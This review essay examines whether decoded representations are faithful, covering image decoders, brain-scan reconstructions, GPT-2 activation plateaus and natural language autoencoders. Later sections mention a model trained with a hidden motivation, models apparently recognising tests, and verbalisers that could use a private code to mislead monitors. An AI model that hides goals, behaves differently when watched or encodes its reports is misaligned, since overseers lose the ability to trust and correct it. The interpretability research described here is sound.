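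During training, a small network called the projector sits on top of the main network, the backbone, and the training objective applies only to the projector's output. Researchers usually discard the projector afterwards and use the backbone's representation. Bordes and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each of the two representations. Images decoded from the same backbone representation varied little, with even an animal's pose and size staying the same, while those decoded from the same projector representation varied much more. The backbone seems to retain more detail because the training objective isn't applied directly to its output.

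They also had evidence that didn't depend on a decoder. Simple classifiers trained on the backbone codes of four networks were right about the ImageNet class for 69 to 75 percent of images, compared with only 61 to 65 percent for those trained on the projector codes.

The length of the code may explain part of the difference. The network DINO has a projector code of 256 numbers, an eighth the length of its backbone code. Another network, Barlow Twins, has a projector code of 8,192 numbers, and samples from it looked much like samples from the backbone.

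The method also helped show what had gone wrong in training. One network had learned only from cropped copies, without changes in colour. A classifier using its codes labelled 95 percent of the training images correctly but only about 20 percent of new ones. When Bordes and colleagues decoded the network's code for a guitar, the samples had the guitar's colours but nothing of its shape, which suggests the network had relied on colour to match the copies.

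A similar test on a network after a single pass through its training images turned a parrot into recognisable vehicles with similar colours. Although the vehicles belonged to the wrong class, comparing them with the parrot shows that the code already contained its colours but not yet its shape.

### Encoding the samples again

Bordes and colleagues tested their decoders by encoding each generated sample and ranking the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by how close their codes were to the sample's code. A rank of 1 means the closest image was the one whose code the decoder had received. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank, so second place scores one half.

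| Encoder | Mean rank | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Barlow Twins | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SwAV | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| SimCLR | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Supervised network | 5.65 | 0.69 |

Samples from the supervised network in the last row, which was trained on class labels, also varied more than those from the self-supervised backbones, especially in the background. Bordes and colleagues conclude that the supervised network's code contains little information about backgrounds. But its worse rank could also mean that the decoder followed this code less faithfully, in which case the decoder would have caused some of the variation.

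They attribute the rank to the supervised training. A supervised network learns to give all the images of a class similar codes, while self-supervised training pushes the codes of different images apart. When codes are close together, a tiny error is enough to make another image the nearest one. This explanation is plausible, and a mean rank of 5.65 among 50,000 images is still very good. The reciprocal ranks imply that the original was the closest image for at least 38 percent of the samples.

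A rank can't settle the question, because it depends on how crowded the codes are as well as on the size of the decoder's error. Distances would be more useful. For DINO and SimCLR, Bordes and colleagues show examples in which the samples' codes were closer to the original code than the code of any ImageNet training image was. For the supervised network, one could compare how far the code moves between the original photograph and a sample with how far it moves after a harmless change to the photograph, such as a slight crop. If the sample is no further away than the cropped photograph, the network treats the new background much like the old one, and the variation does show lost information. If the sample is much further away, the decoder has missed something in the code.

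Another experiment shows that the supervised network's decoder follows the class information in the code. Bordes and colleagues made changes to a photograph of a dog that were too small to see but were designed to make a classifier trained on the network's codes label it a lion. The decoder then produced an image of a lion. With self-supervised encoders, the decoded images still showed dogs until the changes to the photograph became visible. A decoder that only restored the photograph would have produced a dog in every case. The experiment doesn't test whether the decoder follows background information as closely.

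For a photograph of the Earth, Bordes and colleagues also show samples decoded from a ResNet-50 with random weights, next to samples from trained networks. They don't discuss these samples or give a rank for the untrained network. The comparison would be useful because it would show how much of a faithful decoding depends on learning. A network can preserve information without learning anything. For example, if we multiply the 784 pixels of a digit by a 784-by-784 table of random numbers, the result almost certainly determines the digit exactly, and a good enough decoder could draw it perfectly.

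Poor pictures are also ambiguous, because the fault may lie in the decoder rather than the code. The decoder trained on ImageNet had trouble with the codes of segmentation masks, which are flat coloured maps that mark the roads, cars and people in a street scene. Bordes and colleagues then trained a new decoder on masks, using codes from the same DINO encoder, which had been trained only on ImageNet. The new decoder redrew the masks almost exactly, so the codes already contained the information it needed.

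They also ran a version of the noise test to generate new images, adding a small amount of random noise to the codes of training photographs and decoding the results. The images looked realistic apart from a few oddities, such as a dog with two heads and a cross between an elephant and a horse. The paper doesn't report the size of the noise relative to the spread of the codes, so the test doesn't show how much disturbance the codes can tolerate.

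The later I-JEPA paper applied the same kind of decoder to a self-supervised network that predicts the codes of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. Across samples, the predicted part had the right pose, such as the back of a bird or the top of a car, while fine detail and background varied. The paper concluded that the predictions leave out such detail. But the decoder received only an average of the predicted codes over the hidden region, and averaging can itself remove detail. The variation shows what the average lacks, and the separate predictions may contain more.

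### Similar pictures that a network treats differently

A decoded image can closely resemble the input and still affect the network differently. Wu, Goodman and Ermon (2021) raise this problem about their own images in *Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs*. They trained a classifier together with a decoder that had to reconstruct the input from the activations of any of the classifier's eight layers. This joint training also shaped the activations, so the images are evidence about this classifier and not about one trained in the ordinary way.

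The decoded images changed from layer to layer. For pictures of clothing, the images from later layers lost patterns, logos and shoe straps, and a tank top became an ordinary T-shirt. When the classifier made a mistake, the images gradually came to resemble the wrong class, and in one photograph of a celebrity a hat faded into the background. The images may not be a reliable record of the classifier's reasoning, because training only required them to match the input's pixels. Wu and colleagues warn that an image could do this and still lead the classifier to a completely different answer, which would make it a poor explanation of what the classifier does.

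The drift towards typical examples also has a simpler explanation. A decoder trained on squared pixel error averages the images it can't tell apart, so the ordinary T-shirt may show only that the layer no longer distinguishes it from a tank top.

One can test for the problem by giving the decoded image back to the classifier. Wu and colleagues did this when training a second model, which also had to assign the correct label to decoded images. That makes the model more useful but isn't quite right for explanation. If the classifier labels a dress as a shirt, it should also label a faithful decoded image as a shirt, but this training pushes it towards the label "dress". Wu and colleagues suggest that future work could require the classifier to give the decoded image the same label it gave the input. With ten classes, even this would be a loose test. The round-trip check of Bordes and colleagues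 is much stricter because it compares whole codes.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether a feature missing from the decoded images was missing from the activations. They wanted a network that detects beards without using information about baldness, so they trained it until a separate classifier could no longer detect baldness in the decoded images. But the decoder might have learned to produce images in which that classifier missed baldness, while the activations still contained the information. They therefore froze the network and trained a simple classifier to detect baldness directly from its last hidden layer. This classifier scored 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for an ordinary network. This is good evidence that most of the easily accessible information about baldness was gone, which the decoded images alone could not have established.

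### Training the decoder on other data

If a decoded picture depends mainly on the code, a decoder trained on different images should produce a similar picture. Giulivi, Carman and Boracchi (2022) tried this in *Perception Visualization*, as part of a method for explaining a classifier's mistakes. They trained a decoder to reconstruct photographs from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, then displayed only the regions that had influenced the classifier's prediction. The training objective penalised differences in pixels and visual structure, as well as differences between the codes of the original and decoded images.

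Giulivi and colleagues trained their original decoder on the 8,077 photographs used to train the classifier. To check whether the decoder's training affected the pictures, they trained another on 8,000 random ImageNet photographs and compared the outputs on four examples. Both decoders produced traces of a train, a dog or a television that helped to explain the classifier's errors. The researchers conclude that the pictures depend heavily on the representation and not on the details of decoder training.

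The check is a good idea, because two decoders are unlikely to add the same wrong object by chance. But ImageNet also contains many trains, dogs and televisions, so the two decoders had learned similar things. It would be stronger evidence if a decoder trained without images of dogs still produced a dog's shape. Giulivi and colleagues judged the similarity by eye, and four examples are too few to show how often two decoders disagree. The experiment with segmentation masks shows that they can disagree a lot when their training images differ enough.

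Giulivi and colleagues also tested whether the decoded pictures help people identify the classifier's answer. In an online survey, 98 participants saw 30 photographs, each with an explanation, and chose which of four classes the classifier had given, or said that they couldn't tell. Forty participants saw decoded pictures as the explanations. The other 58 saw heat maps from Grad-CAM, a standard method that highlights influential regions of the photograph.

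| Explanation | Classifier wrong (14 photographs) | Classifier right (16 photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 8.3% | 95.9% |
| Decoded picture | 35.0% | 75.5% |

People with heat maps mostly named what was really in the photograph, which is the wrong choice whenever the classifier errs. People with decoded pictures were four times as likely to identify the error, and their 35 percent success rate is above the 25 percent expected from guessing among the classes. But the blurry pictures also misled people about the classifier's correct answers. Over all 30 photographs, the two groups did almost equally well, with about 57 percent correct for decoded pictures and 55 percent for heat maps. The pictures therefore give some information about the classifier's mistakes, but they help little overall if the user doesn't already know that the classifier is wrong.

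### Images reconstructed from brain scans

The most thorough case against trusting recognisable outputs comes from neuroscience. A person looks at photographs while a scanner records activity in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels. Researchers train a regression to predict, from this activity, the code that an existing image network would produce for the same photograph. A generator then turns the predicted code into an image. If the method works on new photographs, the image shows what the person was looking at.

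In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined two such methods whose results had looked remarkably realistic: Takagi and Nishimoto's method, and Ozcelik and VanRullen's Brain-Diffuser. Both use brain activity to predict a variational autoencoder's code, which is decoded into a rough first image. A diffusion model then reworks this image, guided by predicted features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

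Both original studies used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains about 30,000 brain recordings for each of eight people. Shirakawa and colleagues largely reproduced the good results on this dataset. They then ran the same methods on Deeprecon, whose test images include simple geometric shapes and photographs from categories that don't appear in training. The outputs still looked realistic but matched the originals much less well. Even for the geometric shapes, the methods produced realistic images that had little to do with the shapes.

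An older and simpler method, iCNN, worked on both datasets. Two of Shirakawa's co-authors had helped to develop it, and Deeprecon was collected for that earlier work, so the comparison would be more convincing if an independent group repeated it. The newer methods may also need more data than Deeprecon's roughly 8,000 recordings per person. But too little data can't explain why a failed reconstruction looks like a convincing photograph of something else.

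### Shuffled brain data

Takagi and Nishimoto generated five images for each test photograph and showed the one most similar to it. To find out how much this selection contributed, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the brain recordings across test photographs, independently for each voxel. Each voxel kept the same set of values, but the values assigned to a photograph no longer carried information about it.

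They first used the shuffled data only for the rough image and took the CLIP features from the real recordings. Keeping the best of five images gave plausible results. They then used shuffled data for both the rough image and the CLIP features, so nothing in the input depended on the photograph, and still found convincing matches among the selected images.

This is a negative control, and the procedure failed it. Choosing the output that most resembles the target adds information about the target after decoding, whatever the code contains. Shirakawa and colleagues show selected examples but give no success rate, so the experiment shows that convincing matches can arise without any information from the brain, but not how often. It also doesn't show that the original results contained no such information. Measuring that would require comparing scores for real and shuffled data under the same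 selection rule. The criticism of the selection doesn't apply to Brain-Diffuser, whose developers didn't choose images this way. Takagi and Nishimoto dropped the practice in a later report, where they showed three of the five images, picked at random.

Selection works better when the test photographs are of only a few kinds. Shirakawa and colleagues plotted the CLIP features of the captions in the Natural Scenes Dataset and found about 40 clusters, most of which they could describe in a word, such as "giraffe" or "tennis". The training and test photographs came from the same clusters, and many test photographs had nearly the same content and layout as photographs in the training set. A method could therefore produce a good match by identifying the category and generating a typical example.

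### Category or individual photograph

To distinguish these possibilities, Shirakawa and colleagues tested whether the code predicted from brain activity identified the exact photograph. They compared each predicted code with the true codes of the test photograph and all 8,859 training photographs, and counted the prediction as correct only if the test photograph's code was the most similar. The success rate was close to zero for Brain-Diffuser's CLIP features and moderate for the features iCNN uses, which come from intermediate layers of the image classifier VGG19.

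A code can score near zero in this test and still contain accurate information about categories. If the predicted code always gave the right one of 40 equally common categories and nothing more, the method would have to guess among about 220 of the 8,860 photographs and would succeed less than half a percent of the time. The result does show that the CLIP predictions don't capture the differences between one photograph of a giraffe and another well enough to pick out the right one.

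They next tested the regression on categories it had not been trained on. They divided the photographs into 40 clusters, removed one cluster, such as skiing, from the training data, and predicted codes for its photographs. They then checked whether each predicted code was closest to the average code of its own cluster. Accuracy was often 0 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing, and it was much higher when a training set of the same size included the cluster. The predictions had moved into the clusters that remained in training, so for the CLIP features, the regression was behaving like a classifier that can only choose among the categories it has learned.

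Pairwise identification, a more common measure, did not detect this. It only requires the predicted code to be more similar to the correct photograph's code than to one other test photograph's code. Scores were often above the 50 percent expected by chance, even for clusters absent from the regression's training data. For example, the code predicted for a photograph of a skier may land in the surfing cluster but still be closer to the correct code than to the code for a plate of food.

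Shirakawa and colleagues calculate how high the score can get without any information about individual photographs. Suppose that there are $k$ equally common categories, that the method can only guess between photographs of the same category, and that it is right with probability $q$ when the categories differ. With many test photographs the expected accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot 0.5 + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)q.$$

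With two categories and $q=1$, the accuracy is 75 percent. With 40 categories it is 98.8 percent, so a method that recovers only the category could get a nearly perfect score.

### Why predictions stay close to the training images

Shirakawa and colleagues trace the failure on new categories to a property of linear regression. Let $X$ be a table with the brain activity for each training photograph in a row, and $Y$ the matching table of codes. Ridge regression, the type of regression they analyse, finds the weights

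$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y,$$

where $\lambda$ limits the size of the weights and $I$ is the identity matrix. For new brain activity $x$, the predicted code is

$$\hat y = W^\top x = Y^\top m = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,y_i, \qquad m = X(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}x.$$

Here $y_i$ is the true code of training photograph $i$, and the number $m_i$ depends only on brain activity. Every prediction is therefore a weighted sum of the training photographs' codes. The weights can be negative, so a prediction needn't be an ordinary average, but the method can never predict a code that isn't such a sum.

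Suppose a code has two numbers, one for colour (1 for red, −1 for blue) and one for shape (1 for round, −1 for square). If the training pictures show only red balls and blue cubes, their codes are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The regression can predict only weighted sums of these codes, and the two numbers in any such sum are equal. It therefore can't predict the code of a red cube, $(1,-1)$, from any brain activity, even if the brain recorded colour and shape separately and without error.

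Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. It could also explain why shuffled data produced convincing images. Meaningless brain activity still produces a weighted sum of training codes, and if those codes fall into a few clusters, the generator receives a code close to that of a typical photograph.

The formula holds for every ridge regression, including successful ones, so it isn't an objection to the method by itself. Adding a single red cube to the example would let the sums reach every possible code. Success depends on how varied the training codes are. In simulations with 500,000 training examples, a regression trained on few clusters never identified a new cluster, but one trained on enough clusters did as well on new clusters as on familiar ones. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions in the code, which is encouraging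 because covering every combination of features would require exponentially many.

The derivation also assumes that the regression uses the same voxels to predict every number in the code. If different voxels predict colour and shape, each number gets its own weights $m_i$, and the prediction can combine red with square. Some earlier methods selected voxels this way. Shirakawa and colleagues say that more flexible networks have the same problem and may adapt even more closely to the training clusters, though their formula doesn't cover such networks.

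### Starting from the correct code

Even a perfect prediction of an image's code from brain activity would be of little use if the generator couldn't turn that code into the right image. Shirakawa and colleagues therefore ran what they call a recovery check, in which they computed the true code of each test photograph and gave it directly to the generator, without using brain data. The result shows the best a method could achieve with an ideal brain scan.

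Both methods that use CLIP features returned images with similar content but a visibly different appearance, while iCNN's images closely resembled the originals. In Brain-Diffuser, the autoencoder's code alone produced an image very similar to the photograph, while the images generated from CLIP features differed from it. So part of the mismatch in the published reconstructions comes from the choice of code and generator, and better brain recordings wouldn't remove it.

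A deep layer of a network can preserve the details of an image. In further checks on VGG19, which has 19 layers, Shirakawa and colleagues searched for an image that would reproduce the true activations of one layer. Adjusting the pixels directly gave reasonable results up to about the 11th layer, and using a generator trained on natural images extended this to the 15th. The generator can supply realistic detail of its own, so only a comparison with the original can show that the additional detail is correct.

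They conclude that the realistic reconstructions are largely a mixture of classification and hallucination, in which the brain data supplies a category and the diffusion model generates a convincing picture of it. They tested two methods, using recordings from one person in each dataset, so their conclusion is better supported for those methods than for the field as a whole. They also accept that pictures of a decoded category can be useful, provided nobody presents them as reconstructions of what a person saw.

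They explain with Bayes' rule why realistic images used to be more persuasive. Let $T$ mean that an output is true to the photograph and $R$ that it looks realistic. Then

$$\Pr[T\mid R] = \frac{\Pr[R\mid T]\,\Pr[T]}{\Pr[R]}.$$

Suppose one output in ten is faithful to the photograph, and all of these look realistic. If an old generator makes only 2 percent of the unfaithful outputs look realistic, a realistic image has about an 85 percent chance of being faithful. If a modern diffusion model makes 90 percent of them look realistic, that chance falls to 11 percent, although the method extracts the same amount of information from the brain.

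## Decoding a language model's activations into text

A language model contains a decoder for its own activations. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a vector, called an activation, for every token. The later layers turn these vectors into a probability for each possible next token. An experimenter can therefore add noise to an activation at one layer and let the remaining layers decode it. Because these layers are part of the model, a change in the output is evidence that the model uses whatever the noise altered.

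This only shows how the activation affects the next token. To describe what an activation contains, researchers train a separate decoder that writes text. The decoder can write fluently about things the activation doesn't contain, much as the image generators produced convincing photographs from shuffled brain data.

### Noise inside GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, disturbed activations in GPT2-small, an early language model whose activations are vectors of 768 numbers. They gave it ten-token pieces of web text and rotated only the last token's activation, near the start of the network, in a random direction without changing its length. They then measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the rotation. The divergence barely rose until the rotation reached 40 degrees, which moves a vector by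 68 percent of its length. They call this flat region around a real activation an activation plateau. When they started from artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output changed almost immediately.

Their explanation relies on superposition, the theory that a model represents more features than an activation has numbers by giving each feature a direction nearly at right angles to the others. Because the angles aren't exact, each active feature slightly changes the values of the rest, and the network needs a way to suppress these small errors. Random noise is spread over thousands of features, so it should mostly be too weak to affect the output, while a change concentrated on a few features should affect it at a smaller size.

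An unchanged prediction is a stricter test than a recognisable output, because fluent text about something else would fail it. But different inputs can lead to the same prediction, as "The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower stands in" both lead to "Paris". The later layers could also be using the nine tokens that Heimersheim and Mendel left undisturbed. Heimersheim, who ran the experiments, warned that the plateaus might only show that GPT-2 behaves oddly when its activations are unlike real ones.

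To test whether some directions are more sensitive than others, they used the difference between two real activations as a stand-in for a feature direction. Moving one real activation towards another changed the output sooner than moving it towards an artificial one, as the theory predicted. However, Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. Moving a fraction $t$ of the way from $x$ to $y$ gives

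$$x+t(y-x)=(1-t)x+ty,$$

so the step removes part of the original activation as well as adding something new. They therefore tried directions $y_1-y_2$, the difference between two other activations, which leave $x$ in place. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are artificial activations drawn from the same bell curve, their means cancel, and the result is noise with the covariance of real activations.

They tested these directions on about two million tokens in a middle layer of GPT2-small. Real and artificial differences had nearly the same effect when the original activation was left in place. Heimersheim later wrote in a note added to the first report that he was less confident in its result on sensitive directions.

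The choice of random directions also affected conclusions about sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, and researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. Every set of sparse-autoencoder directions that Lee and Heimersheim tested had more effect on average than directions drawn evenly from the whole space, so that comparison alone would have made all the autoencoders look successful. Some sets had more effect than random directions with realistic covariance, and others had less. Directions had more effect when they came from autoencoders that used fewer of them at a time.

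### Regions with the same prediction

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved in a straight line between the activations of two prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the smallest model's output stayed almost constant, changed abruptly, and then stayed almost constant again. Between two sentences that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", its output changed at a nearly even rate.

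Janiak and colleagues suggest that the stable regions follow differences in meaning. But "very" and "in" differ mainly in what can grammatically come next, so the regions may instead group activations by the predicted token. Their results show more clearly that the plateaus come from training and not just from the design of the network. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump became sharper in larger models and as training progressed, while the outputs of untrained models changed almost evenly.

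*Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the feedforward blocks. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward block, which processes each token separately. Holding the feedforward blocks' output constant removed the plateaus, while holding the attention blocks' output constant hardly affected them. The feedforward blocks' slopes, measured by the same norm $\|J\|_F$ as a decoder's, peaked at the boundaries between plateaus, so the stability again comes from the network's small slopes around familiar codes.

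### Directions and basins in larger models

Random noise can't single out a direction as a concept, but comparing two directions with mixtures of them can. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, did this in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated an early activation in one direction until the response in a late layer crossed a threshold, which gave an angle $\alpha_1$. They repeated this for a second direction, which gave $\alpha_2$, and for mixtures of the two. They then fitted the exponent $p$ in

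$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p=1,$$

where $\varphi$ sets the mixture and $\alpha$ is the angle at which that mixture crosses the threshold. If $p=2$, mixtures work as well as the pure directions once each is measured in units of its own threshold. If $p$ is larger, mixtures need a stronger push. When both pure directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture needs $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as much sideways movement, which gives the last column of the table.

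| Source of the directions | Mean $p$ | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 4.3% |
| MELBO, a search for the strongest effects | 2.21 | 3.3% |
| Unrelated sentences | 2.05 | 0.8% |
| Main directions of variation in the activations | 2.03 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 0.5% |

For matched sentences, $p$ stayed above 2 in all six models, and it fell steadily to about 2 as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated those directions towards random ones. This is better evidence than a plateau would be that the network treats particular directions specially, but the effect is small. They also searched for directions with a high $p$ and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features, so a high $p$ doesn't establish that a direction stands for a concept.

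In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) propose that a model's layers pull activations towards regions that lead to coherent text, whatever the input. They tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by following circles through pairs of activations. Between two real activations, the layers stretched the space, which kept the two apart. Artificial activations, made by shuffling each coordinate across many real ones, mostly shared a single region, or basin. As these passed through more layers, their lengths began to change as real activations' lengths do, which suggests that the network was correcting them.

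If this account is right, the layers alone should produce coherent text after noise is added, whether or not information about the original input survives. For example, Finlayson and colleagues made Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse a harmless request by moving a single token's activation into the basin for refusals.

### Turning an activation into a description and back

In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced a method that writes out an activation's content in ordinary language (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The method uses two networks, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study.

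1. The original model, which stays frozen, processes a text and produces an activation $h$, which they scale to length one.
2. The verbaliser receives $h$ in place of a token in a fixed prompt and writes a description $z$.
3. The reconstructor reads only $z$ and produces a vector $\hat h$.
4. The verbaliser's reward is $-\|h-\hat h\|^2$, so descriptions that lead to a closer reconstruction become more likely.

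The reconstructor learns at the same time by ordinary regression. This makes the round trip from activation to text and back a training objective rather than just a check. The reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers first train both networks on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text snippets, and then penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting behaviour.

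They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. This fraction typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training on summaries, and it reaches 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished autoencoders.

One experiment tested whether a description reflects something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was given a couplet to complete, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. At the end of the first line, the description already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description and changed related words to match. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, then added the difference to the model's activation. When the intervention was strong enough, "mouse" and "house"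 became the most common endings, though it worked only about half the time. This is much better evidence than a plausible description, because the edited text predicted how the model's behaviour would change.

Descriptions also helped explain why an early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, which paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language.

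Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test on a model that the company had trained to have a hidden motivation. An auditor using text descriptions of the model's activations identified the motivation in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent without them. The method is useful for generating hypotheses, although most attempts failed.

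The descriptions sometimes suggest that a model recognises it is being tested, which is harder to check. They did so on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. This difference could arise because the model represents benchmark problems as tests. But it would also arise if the activation represented only a typical benchmark problem and the verbaliser added that such problems are tests.

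Anthropic warns that explanations can be wrong. The description of the couplet, for instance, quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Readers can easily catch this kind of error by checking the prompt, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to detect. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means.

### Useful descriptions made mostly of unsupported claims

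In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues measured how often this happens by having a language model judge the descriptions in three roles.

The utility judge saw only the description and answered questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense. It also picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates and predicted whether the model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. The source-support judge saw the description and the source text, split the description into individual claims, and marked each as supported, contradicted or unsupported. The writing judge saw only the description and counted instances of unclear wording, contradiction and needless repetition.

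The table shows the results for the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for other companies' open models.

| Model described | Questions about the source answered correctly | Continuation chosen correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the text in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 98% | 93% | 75% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 97% | 83% | 68% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 86% | 98% | 76% | 55% |
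| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 99% | 76% | 57% |

A description can be useful even if most of its claims are unsupported, because many questions need only the general subject. In one example, the source text states that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell, which are all wrong, but a reader can still tell that the text gives someone's real name. Choosing among ten continuations also requires little detail, since it takes only 3.3 bits of information. Adding noise to sentence codes produced a similar pattern, with the topic preserved and the figures wrong.

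Lek and colleagues also used a stricter test. They paired similar source texts and wrote a question for each pair that the two texts answer differently. The judge answered once with the right description and once with the description of the other text. The score is

$$\log\frac{p(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{right description})}{p(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{other description})}.$$

A description that fits both texts equally well scores zero. When new autoencoders were trained for three models using Anthropic's recipe, the average score rose from about 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4 during training. If the judge were equally certain about every pair, its probability for the correct answer would have risen from 65–75 percent to 77–92 percent. The descriptions therefore contain information about the particular text as well as its subject.

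Confabulation increased during the same training. Lek and colleagues combined the share of unsupported or contradicted claims with the number of writing defects in a single index. Its correlation with the fraction of variance explained was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus, the third model. Because the index includes writing defects, these figures don't measure confabulation alone. They also compare checkpoints from the same training runs, and any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated. The result shows that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more truthful descriptions, but it doesn't show that better reconstruction causes the false claims.

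A claim that the source text doesn't support may still be true of the activation. For example, when the early version of Claude answered in Russian, the prompt may not have supported the claim that the user was a native Russian speaker, but the claim fitted the model's behaviour and led researchers to the cause. Lek and colleagues exclude some of these cases by not counting predictions about later text or claims about hidden computation. The three invented names are much less likely to be true of the activation. Support from the source text doesn't prove that the activation contains the information either, because the verbaliser may have guessed correctly.

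### Information that a good reconstruction score can miss

Lek and colleagues identify a weakness in the reward itself. For vectors of length one,

$$\|H-u\|^2=2-2\,H\cdot u,$$

where $H$ is the activation and $u$ the reconstructor's output. If several activations fit a description and their mean is $\mu$, the best possible average error is $2-2\|\mu\|$. The reward therefore depends only on the mean of the activations that fit the description, not on how they are spread.

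Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The mean of the four directions is zero, so without a description the best average error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, which provides one bit of information. But right and left also have a mean of zero, so the best average error is still 2 and the verbaliser's score doesn't improve.

An alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, from which it must remove the noise. Suppose the true activation points right, $(1,0)$, and the noisy copy is $(0.55,0.5)$, with noise of standard deviation 0.6 in each coordinate. Without a description, the probabilities are about 51 percent for right, 44 percent for up, and 2 to 3 percent each for left and down. The best estimate is the weighted average, $(0.48,0.41)$, which has a squared error of 0.44. With the description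 "horizontal", the probability of right rises to 95.5 percent, the estimate becomes $(0.91,0)$, and the error falls to 0.008. The description now earns a reward because it resolves an ambiguity that the noise created.

Flow-NLA adds up these errors over a wide range of noise levels. Lek and colleagues compared it with their own autoencoders trained on the original reward.

| Model | Method | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description |
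|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Original | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Original | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA made the descriptions more reliable, with little change in how well questions about the source could be answered from them, but most of their claims were still unsupported. It helped largely by preventing the increase in confabulation that otherwise occurs during training, since the share of unsupported claims stayed near or below its level after the initial training on summaries.

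The example with four directions doesn't explain why confabulation would fall. It shows that adding true information can fail to raise the original reward, but not that adding false information raises it. Flow-NLA doesn't reward agreement with the source text either. Lek and colleagues caution that all their judgments were automated and that other differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the results to the new reward alone.

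### False descriptions that reconstruct well

A verbaliser and a reconstructor could agree on a private code. Let $V$ be the verbaliser and $R$ the reconstructor, and let $\pi$ be a rule that swaps words, such as "dog" and "cat". If the verbaliser applies the rule and the reconstructor reverses it, then

$$R\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(V(h)))\big)=R(V(h)).$$

The reconstruction is the same, but every description of a dog now mentions a cat. Only the initial training and the penalty for departing from it connect the words to their usual meanings.

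Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, tested how much this initial training matters. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code, changing only the descriptions that Claude wrote for the initial training. In one version, every description ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Training on the reconstruction reward removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

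In another version, they asked Claude to write false statements related to each text. After the initial training, the resulting autoencoder explained only 33 percent of the variance, against 61 percent for an ordinary one. By the end of the reward training, they explained 68 and 70 percent, respectively. Yet when another Claude model checked the claims against the text, 99.3 percent of those from the autoencoder trained on false statements were still implausible. The ordinary autoencoder's share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 percent during the reward training.

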